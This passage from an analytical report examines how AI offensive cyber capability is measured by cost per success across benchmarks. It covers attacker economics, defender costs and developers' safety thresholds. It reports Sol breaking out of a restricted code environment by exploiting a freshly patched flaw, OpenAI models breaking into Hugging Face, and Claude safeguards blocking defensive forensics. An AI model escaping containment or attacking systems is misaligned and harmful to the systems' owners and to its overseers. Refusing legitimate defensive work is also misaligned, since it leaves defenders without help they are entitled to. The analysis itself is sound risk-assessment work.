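Irregular's descriptions of the benchmark suggest some reasons why scores could change without a change in the model. In July, Irregular reported each model's success rate with the harness that worked best for it, so a better harness would raise the score of an unchanged model. It also said that it adjusts the difficulty ratings after seeing how models perform. In September, it said that some challenges require a new flaw while others can be solved with a known one. More challenges that can be solved with a known flaw would help any model.

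Real products also change during a test. Irregular describes one case in which Sol had to break out of a restricted environment for running code. The software's developers had published a fix 55 minutes before the test began, but it was not yet in the installed version. Sol noticed the fix, worked out which weakness it repaired, and completed an attack five hours after the fix appeared. The corrected version came out four days later. If Irregular had run the test a day earlier, Sol would not have had this clue, and a week later the attack might not have worked on the current version.

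This drawback of testing on current products affects cost at least as much as the success rate, because an attack that starts from a published fix can be much cheaper than one that requires finding the flaw from scratch. Two models' FrontierCyber results are comparable only if Irregular tests both models on the same product versions and with the same public information. In September, Irregular at least used the same snapshot of the benchmark for Sol and Astra.

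Astra's 38% is 2.5 times Sol's 15% from September, which was measured on the same set of challenges. Comparing it with Sol's earlier baseline of 10%, from July, gives a ratio of 3.9 and overstates the latest improvement.

### GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI charged the same list prices for GPT-5.5 and Sol when Sol came out, so this comparison doesn't depend on how the evaluator treats prices. Irregular found that the average cost per success on its challenges was similar or slightly higher with Sol. Success rates on the short challenges and CyScenarioBench were also nearly the same, which suggests the cost of a run hardly changed on those tests.

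On FrontierCyber, Sol solved 1.8 times as large a share of the challenges as GPT-5.5. If the cost per success was similar there too, Sol must have spent about 1.8 times as much on each challenge, and the extra successes would then come from more work per challenge. The difference of 19 to 11 could also be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten.

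Two models can solve the same number of scenarios but not the same ones. GPT-5.5 and Sol both solved 7 of the 11 scenarios in CyScenarioBench, but OpenAI says that Sol solved one that GPT-5.5 did not. GPT-5.5 must therefore have solved one that Sol did not, unless its total had changed since April. With such low success rates, these differences could easily be due to luck.

OpenAI reports that Sol completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. At equal token prices, Sol's cost per success was lower unless its runs used more than 3.5 times as many tokens as GPT-5.5's. That is unlikely, because GPT-5.5's eight failures probably used much of the 100 million tokens allowed per run. A complete attack on this network therefore probably became cheaper from GPT-5.5 to Sol, although the two models cost about the same per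 success on Irregular's tests.

OpenAI first reported one success in ten for GPT-5.5, the baseline for this comparison, but later reports gave two and AISI has since given three. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as Sol's lead would appear about 2% of the time with one success for GPT-5.5, 7% with two and 18% with three. The evidence for an improvement is therefore much weaker with AISI's count than with OpenAI's first one.

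### Sol to GPT-6 Astra

By one estimate, Astra's successes cost a third as much as Sol's, but it is unclear whether that estimate includes failed runs. Irregular refers to the cost of successful runs, while OpenAI reports "API costs per successful solution", which could mean the cost of all runs divided by the number of successes.

Astra solved 2.5 times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol. If the estimate of one third refers to cost per success and holds there, the higher success rate accounts for most of the improvement, and the average attempt became only about 16% cheaper.

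If the drop to a third of the former cost instead describes only successful runs, the change in cost per success depends on what failed runs cost. Assuming that successful and failed runs cost the same with Sol, the cost per success fell by a factor of about 3.4 if failures cost as much with Astra as with Sol, and by about 7.6 if they also fell to a third. On either reading, Astra has a clear advantage at equal token prices, but the size of that advantage could differ by more than a factor of two.

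Customers would have seen a smaller fall in cost per success, because Astra's tokens are more expensive than Sol's. If Astra's cost per success is a third of Sol's at equal token prices, the example run used earlier to compare price lists implies that Astra's cost is about 37% lower than Sol's at Sol's launch price and 17% lower at Sol's promotional price. Two thirds is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gain in efficiency, but it overstates how much an attacker saved.

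The estimate covers all of Irregular's benchmarks together, and Astra's progress varied widely among them. On CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%, which would cut the cost per success by more than half even if each run cost the same. In evasion, it rose by one percentage point. OpenAI also reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 short challenges, whereas Sol had solved all 22 in July. Astra succeeded on every run in the other two fields, so both challenges it missed must be in evasion. A cost ratio for each field would show whether successful evasion also became cheaper.

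CyScenarioBench shrank from 11 scenarios to 10 between the two reports. Sol's count went from 7 of 11 to 6 of 10, so Irregular may have removed a scenario that Sol could solve. Sol's average fell from 28% to 27%, so if its other results stayed the same, it succeeded on that scenario in roughly 40% of runs. CyScenarioBench is the steadiest of Irregular's three tests, and no model's published average on it has moved by more than two points between reports.

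### Which models can be compared

The six steps from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-6 Astra differ in what they allow a reader to conclude:

| Step | Success rates | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex | Comparable in the February tests | Different challenges, probably different prices |
| GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex | Different harnesses | No figure for GPT-5.3-Codex |
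| GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 | Published separately | No figures |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Reported together on CyScenarioBench | Fell by a factor of 2.7 on CyScenarioBench |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Reported together | About the same or slightly higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Same snapshot of FrontierCyber | Fell to about a third at equal token prices |

Each of the last three steps is good enough to use by itself. Multiplying them would not give a reliable figure for the progress from GPT-5.4 to Astra, because the first ratio covers only long scenarios, while the last covers all of Irregular's tests and assumes equal prices.

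The choice of prices alone makes a large difference. If the factor of 2.7 reflects list prices, and costs stayed level from GPT-5.5 to Sol, the total fall at constant prices is about 16-fold. At list prices, using Sol's launch price, it is only about fourfold. Neither figure comes from a fixed set of tasks.

The dollar figures from December 2025 cannot be linked to these cost ratios, because no published ratio connects GPT-5.2-Codex with GPT-5.4. Nobody can therefore work out from the published results what the network attacks that cost $32.80 with GPT-5.2-Codex would cost with Astra. Irregular could fill the gap by running both models on the same short challenges in the same harness, as long as OpenAI still offers GPT-5.2-Codex.

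OpenAI's own test results have similar breaks between models and don't include costs. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios on OpenAI's simulated networks, three more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater persistence. Each run of a more persistent model may also cost more, so the higher pass rate doesn't show that attacks became cheaper. The July card for the GPT-5.6 models no longer includes these networks.

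The same card introduced a set of 63 contest challenges, which OpenAI selected because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them even with a lot of computing power. This leaves newer models more room to improve, but it puts GPT-5.3-Codex at a disadvantage, because some of its failures during the selection will have been bad luck. The set is suitable for comparing Sol with GPT-5.5. Comparing either model with GPT-5.3-Codex would overstate the progress, because GPT-5.3-Codex would have a higher cost per success on this set than on challenges chosen without regard to its results.

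### Anthropic's models

Anthropic has published one of the few comparisons that cover more than two generations. In a December 2025 study of smart contracts, it reported that the number of tokens per successful exploit had fallen by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models. The newest model could therefore produce about 3.4 exploits with the tokens the oldest needed for one. If the rate of decline was constant, each generation needed about a third fewer tokens per exploit than the one before.

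Counting tokens keeps price changes out of the comparison, which makes it easier to extend across several models than Irregular's series. But if the count covers only successful runs, it has the same drawback as the cost of a successful run.

Later results for Anthropic's models show more about capability than about cost. Claude Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many ExploitGym flaws as Opus 4.6, whose runs cost $21.76 each. The two models' costs per success would have been equal if Mythos Preview's runs had cost about $228 each. ExploitBench included 21 browser flaws that only Mythos Preview could fully exploit at the time, so there was no earlier cost per success to compare for those flaws.

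In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The costs of the OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches don't resolve this, because they cover only Mythos Preview. A comparison would require running an older model on the same code with the same budget.

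### Attacks that no earlier model completed

OpenAI's expert-led tests of Astra also had no earlier price to compare with. Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, without advice from the supervising experts. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Astra exploited the operating system in less than 12 hours.

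Neither GPT-5.5 nor Sol completed such attacks in an earlier series of OpenAI tests on well-protected software. But OpenAI noted that Sol was better at recognising which leads to pursue, and that it turned one flaw into a partial attack where GPT-5.5 had only caused a crash. A cost per milestone would have shown this improvement.

The hours are also a poor measure of cost. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of the task at the same time. At that limit, the 41 hours on the browser would amount to more than 2,600 hours of work by a single agent, and OpenAI doesn't say how many tokens the agents used. The cost also depends on what counts as success. Stopping at the first break-in would have saved 12 hours, but the attack might not have worked against the browser people actually use.

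AISI's December 2026 report on Zero Energy, a simulated network, gives a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both Astra models solved the network in every completed run, and Sol never did. The cost per success for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore probably close to $168, though it could be higher if a few runs were much more expensive than the median or if money was spent on runs that did not finish.

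A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Without the extra access, the attack might have taken longer or failed in some runs, so $168 may be too low for the task AISI designed. The network also had no active defenders, so the price doesn't include the cost of avoiding detection or of starting again after being caught.

Sol's failures reveal little about how far the price fell. If Sol had failed in ten runs at $168 each, its cost per success would be at least about $560 by the rule of three. That would show only that GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than a third as much per success. The real difference could be a thousandfold, or Sol might be unable to complete the attack at any price.

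The two Astra models can be compared directly because both always succeeded, but part of any difference in cost would come from OpenAI's token prices. The newer model's $168 worth of tokens would cost about $280 at GPT-6 Astra's prices if their mix resembled the example run. A fall from $280 to $168 would therefore mean that the newer model used the same number of tokens at lower prices.

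## What a dollar figure says about real attackers

Almost any criminal could afford a $168 attack. Whether anyone would carry it out against a real company depends on what the break-in is worth and on what happens when an attempt fails.

### Attackers for whom money is the main barrier

Irregular recommends cost per success mainly for judging the threat from criminals of limited means who attack many systems and don't care which ones they get into. Such attackers can usually try again, because a failed attack over the internet often leaves the target unchanged. They are also unlikely to be punished, because it is hard to prove who was responsible. Irregular adds that defenders have to pick out the real threats from failed attacks and harmless traffic, and that thorough monitoring can cost more than the attack.

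The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows the defenders' problem. According to lucavauda, the models took 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere, and the few that worked were hard to see among the failures. Hugging Face's security software connected the signals, but it rated the alert too low to wake the staff on call.

Money matters less if an attacker lacks the skill to use the model. RAND, an American research organisation, previously found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with offensive security tasks. Its newer study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the agents available by April 2026 make such attacks possible for people without special expertise. If so, cost per success applies to more attackers now than it did in 2025.

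Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports that attackers sent AI agents against more than 1,200 websites and broke into more than 100 companies, in some cases for roughly $50. The $50 may not include the cost of failed attempts. If every attempt cost $50 and about one in twelve worked, the cost per successful attack was about $600.

### The break-even condition

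An attack pays if it brings in more than it costs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express this in what they call a toy model of a criminal group that wants only money:

value = gain per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An attacker breaks even when the number of victims equals the cost divided by the gain per victim. This explains why criminals have mostly ignored software with few users. A program with 10,000 users is usually easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so the larger program is the better investment.

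If an attacker earns $20 per victim and the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit falls from $50,000 to $5,000, the attacker needs 250 victims to break even instead of 2,500.

| Victims | Income | Profit at a cost of $50,000 | Profit at a cost of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,950,000 | $1,995,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | −$30,000 | $15,000 |
| 100 | $2,000 | −$48,000 | −$3,000 |

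The tenfold fall in cost raises the profit from attacking the largest target by only about 2%, but it makes attacking the target with 1,000 victims profitable, when before it lost money. Cheaper attacks therefore matter most to people whose software used to be too obscure to be worth attacking.

In the model, the attacker pays once for an exploit that works on every victim. Many security tests instead measure the cost of breaking into a single system, which an attacker would have to pay again for each new victim. Each break-in then has to cover its own cost, however many victims there are. If the cost per success falls from $100 to $10, attacking a victim worth $50 goes from a $50 loss to a $40 profit.

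Some attacks have both a one-time cost and a cost per victim. If the exploit costs $5,000 to develop and $10 to use on each victim, the attacker keeps only $10 of the $20 from each victim and needs 500 victims to break even instead of 250.

A model that is no better at breaking in could still make attacks more profitable by raising the gain per victim, which cost per success does not measure. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested this by searching half a million emails from the bankrupt company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300, though almost a third of its results were wrong. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its results were right. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100 for the same search, which would be worth paying if a password brought in more than about 40 cents.

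For the most valuable targets, the cost of running a model seldom stops an attacker. lucavauda notes that Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offers up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone and up to $3 million for one on the Chrome browser. At those prices, a search would be profitable whether it cost $20,000 or $200,000, so whether the model can succeed at all matters far more. The prices would probably fall if many people could find such exploits cheaply.

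### When failures have consequences

Cost per success is a poor guide when a failed attempt can alert the defenders or close the way in. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of runs at $4 a run, so each success costs $200 on average. If the attacker can make only five attempts before the defenders react, the chance of success is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Those attempts cost $20, and spending another $10,000 would not raise that chance.

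A more expensive model can be the better choice for this attacker:

| | Cheap model | Reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $4 | $200 |
| Success rate | 2% | 40% |
| Cost per success | $200 | $500 |
| Chance of success in five attempts | 9.6% | 92% |
| Cost per success if each failure costs another $100 | $5,100 | $650 |

The last row treats the consequences of failure as an expense, such as replacing a blocked account or a rented server. If each failure costs an extra *L* dollars, then:

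cost per success = *c*/*p* + *L* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

The cheap model fails 49 times for every success, and the reliable one fails 1.5 times, so the reliable model is cheaper once a failure costs more than about $6. In published figures, *L* is zero, which favours models that fail often and cheaply.

For some attackers, no realistic sum would cover the damage from a failure. Irregular's example is a skilled group, often working for a state, that wants to get into one particular system. Discovery could have legal or political consequences and lead the defenders to strengthen the whole system. Reliability can then matter more than cost, which is similar to OpenAI's emphasis on consistency. Irregular suggests weighing cost together with how sensitive the target is, how much exposure the attacker can tolerate, what people contribute to the attack, and how many attempts are possible before someone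 notices.

One operation can include both situations, such as when an attacker searches for a flaw in a private copy of the software and then attacks a live system. Cost per success is a suitable measure for the search, while the success rate over a few attempts is more suitable for the live attack.

Irregular recommends adding a safety margin to the dollar figures because real attackers may have better agents than its tests use. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be. With a tenfold margin, any task with a measured cost below $10,000 would count as affordable for criminals who can spend $1,000. That margin would cover the 2.5-fold saving that AISI found with one open-weight model, but not the 45-fold saving it found with another.

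### When agents have to choose their own targets

Most tests tell the model which system to attack. Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular measured how much this helps in a study completed around January 2026. They built ten websites with weaknesses modelled on real incidents, and an experienced human tester solved all ten to make sure they were fair. Three leading models of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then attacked the sites.

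When Irregular gave the agents one website at a time, each model solved the same nine. Each success cost under $1 on six websites and between $1 and $10 on the other three, where the models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs at around $2 a run. Irregular counts those three as solved too, because four or five attempts would probably be enough and are unlikely to set off an alarm.

The agents did worse when they had to search the whole domain that hosted the websites. They often found several flags but no longer solved all nine challenges, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped between sites and tested superficial problems, whereas the human tester concentrated on promising signs.

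The cost was still only $1 to $10 per success, but this domain contained an unusually large number of weak websites. If an agent spends $5 on every site and breaks into only one in a hundred, each success costs $500. Irregular warns that its figures for known weak targets don't apply to mass scanning.

Comparisons with human costs also need care. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) reported that the agents did for under $50 what would typically cost close to $100,000 with human researchers. The human figure probably comes from bug bounties, which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Irregular lists bounties for eight of the ten original flaws, and they add up to $92,300, including $12,000 for the one the agents never found. A bounty reflects what the discovery is worth to the company and has to compensate researchers for searches that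 find nothing, while the $50 covers only attacks on websites already known to be weak.

Wiz and Irregular also had an agent investigate a real intrusion at one of Wiz's customers. The agent started with three leads from a preliminary search, took about 500 actions in an hour and found nothing. A human investigator searched more widely and in about five minutes found how the attacker got in. The leads may have misled the agent, since Irregular observed that agents tend to search only in the area suggested by the results they are given.

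Another test on a real network went better. Euronews (2025) reported that ARTEMIS, an agent from Stanford University, came second against ten human testers in a search for flaws in the university's own systems. It found nine flaws, and 82% of its reports were valid, although it missed some flaws that people found. Newer models are also much more capable than those in either study, so the 2- to 2.5-fold penalty for choosing targets may have shrunk.

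### What active defenders would add to the cost

*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Zero Energy as AISI's most difficult range to date, but even this range had no active defenders.

How much defenders would add to the cost per success depends on what they do when they detect an attack. If they stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the attacker can start again from the beginning, the cost roughly doubles, which is a smaller change than the improvement between some model generations. If they close the way in after the first detection, the attacker cannot retry.

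Several layers of defence can multiply the cost of a successful attack. lucavauda describes an attack as a chain of steps whose chances of success multiply. Three controls that each stop half of all attempts would let through one in eight, raising the cost per success about eightfold. One stage of the Hugging Face break-in needed two configuration mistakes at once, and correcting either would have blocked that route.

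This calculation assumes that the controls fail independently. An agent that has learned how to get past one control may find the next one easier, which would make the increase smaller. But if the model cannot get through or around one of the steps, no amount of spending will let it complete the attack.

### Google DeepMind's method of pricing an attack stage by stage

A cheap success on one security task doesn't show that a whole attack has become cheap. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that evaluators look for the attack stages that AI makes much less expensive. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is a sudden fall in the cost of stages that used to keep out all but skilled and well-funded attackers.

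Their method begins with a "basket" of typical attacks. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks and chose seven types, based on how common and harmful they were and how much AI might help. Evaluators then estimate how much time, labour and knowledge each stage of an attack takes a human attacker, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. They design tests for the bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers back most. Finally, they combine the results into a "cost differential score", which can give more weight to common or critical attacks.

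Measuring the cost of a whole attack is useful because a large improvement in one stage may reduce the total much less. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $50,000 goes on finding a flaw. A model that makes this stage ten times cheaper reduces the total to $55,000, a fall of only 45%, but a benchmark that covers only the search for flaws would show a tenfold improvement. Even if finding the flaw became free, the attack would still cost $50,000.

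The total can also understate the change. If an attacker couldn't find the flaw at any price before, a model that finds it for $5,000 makes the attack possible for them for the first time. Rodriguez and colleagues count both reduced costs and removed barriers as reasons for concern.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges, with at most 30 actions per run. They reported success rates but not the cost figures that their method needs. The model solved 12 challenges at least once, none in the hardest category, and succeeded in 16% of runs. The researchers concluded that AI was making attackers faster and more productive but was not yet enabling disruptive change. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now very old, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but the method doesn't depend on any particular model.

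### Cost thresholds in developers' safety policies

Developers' safety policies define thresholds of dangerous capability and the precautions a model needs once it reaches them. Google DeepMind used to define both of its cyberattack thresholds in terms of cost. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) set one threshold at models that could "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on poorly protected organisations. The other applied to high-impact attacks and required "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more".

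The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (2026), no longer mentions cost in its cyber threshold. A model reaches that single threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The change probably came with version 3.0, which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, dates to September 2025. An industry list from February 2026 already has the new wording. Google DeepMind still uses cost in one of its thresholds for AI research, which concerns models that can replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

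That industry list comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and includes the cyber thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of the thresholds specifies a sum of money or a percentage reduction in cost. Anthropic's threshold, as listed there, is the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold comes closest to an economic test because it refers to bottlenecks that prevent attackers from scaling up, but it doesn't specify how far the cost has to fall.

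Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its framework, so its wording may change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold as signs of growing risk.

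A threshold based only on cost has several problems. A tenfold reduction can't be measured without a starting point, and nobody has reliable figures for what serious attacks cost without AI. As the previous example showed, developers would also have to measure every stage of the attack, including human work that their tests leave out. And if the threshold depended on list prices, a developer could avoid reaching it by charging more for the same model.

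But a threshold based only on capability misses the danger of attacks becoming cheaper. Irregular points out that if a model gained no new abilities but became 100 times cheaper, an attack that used to cost $100,000 would cost $1,000, with real consequences. None of the listed thresholds would clearly register that change. OpenAI's 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna was a smaller change of this kind.

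Cost could instead be one input to an estimate of risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) criticises existing policies for reacting to test results without measuring risk, so developers cannot say how much their precautions reduce it. A risk model could combine the cost per success with the number of likely attackers, their budgets and the harm from each attack. The Frontier Model Forum considers thresholds based on risk more direct but hard to apply reliably, because the estimates are so uncertain. For now, developers could keep their capability thresholds and also review a model when its cost per success falls by an agreed factor, whether the cause is a new version, a better harness or a price cut.

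### What the same models cost defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000, was defensive. Defenders also have some advantages over attackers. They don't have to hide their failures, they can often use private source code, and they may be able to repair a flaw without building a working attack.

Defenders usually spend more in total than attackers because they have to deal with every serious flaw, whereas an attacker may need only one. If a program has 20 serious flaws that cost $500 each to find and $2,000 each to repair, defenders would spend $50,000 to find and repair them all, while an attacker might spend only $500 to find one.

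| | Search costs $500 per flaw | Search costs $50 per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds one flaw | $500 | $50 |
| Defender finds and repairs all 20 | $50,000 | $41,000 |

A tenfold fall in the cost of searching for flaws saves the attacker 90% but the defender only 18%, because most of the defender's money goes on repairs. Defenders would save much more if models also made repairs cheaper. Defenders pay only once for each flaw, though, and every later attacker then has to look for one they missed.

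Spending $50,000 to protect a program comes to $5 per user if it has 10,000 users and $500 per user if it has 100. The obscure software that cheaper attacks make worth targeting is therefore also the most expensive to protect per user.

Cleaning up after a successful attack can cost far more than prevention. OpenAI spent three million hours of processor time investigating the Hugging Face incident, and lucavauda cites expert estimates that this was worth $4 million to $15 million. lucavauda compares a middle estimate of $7 million with the $20,000 OpenBSD search, a ratio of 350 to 1. The two figures come from unrelated events, and the $20,000 paid for defensive work, so the ratio isn't a fair measure of the balance between attack and defence. Few companies would investigate on that scale, and lucavauda notes that the protections Hugging Face added afterwards, such as narrower access rights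 and better alerts, were cheap.

Developers have to pay for protection too. Constantin puts the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring of its models at about 20% in additional computing.

Safeguards can make a model harder to use for defenders than for attackers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with Claude models, the models' safeguards treated the work like an attack, according to lucavauda. Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. An attacker could use the same open-weight model without permission, while a defender who wants a more capable closed model may have to apply for access.

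OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited time in which defenders can use advanced models before attackers widely have equivalent ones. How much defenders gain depends on how quickly they can fix flaws and get users to install the fixes. If a flaw takes a day to find and three months to fix everywhere, an attacker who gets an equally capable model a month after the defenders will still find most systems unprotected.
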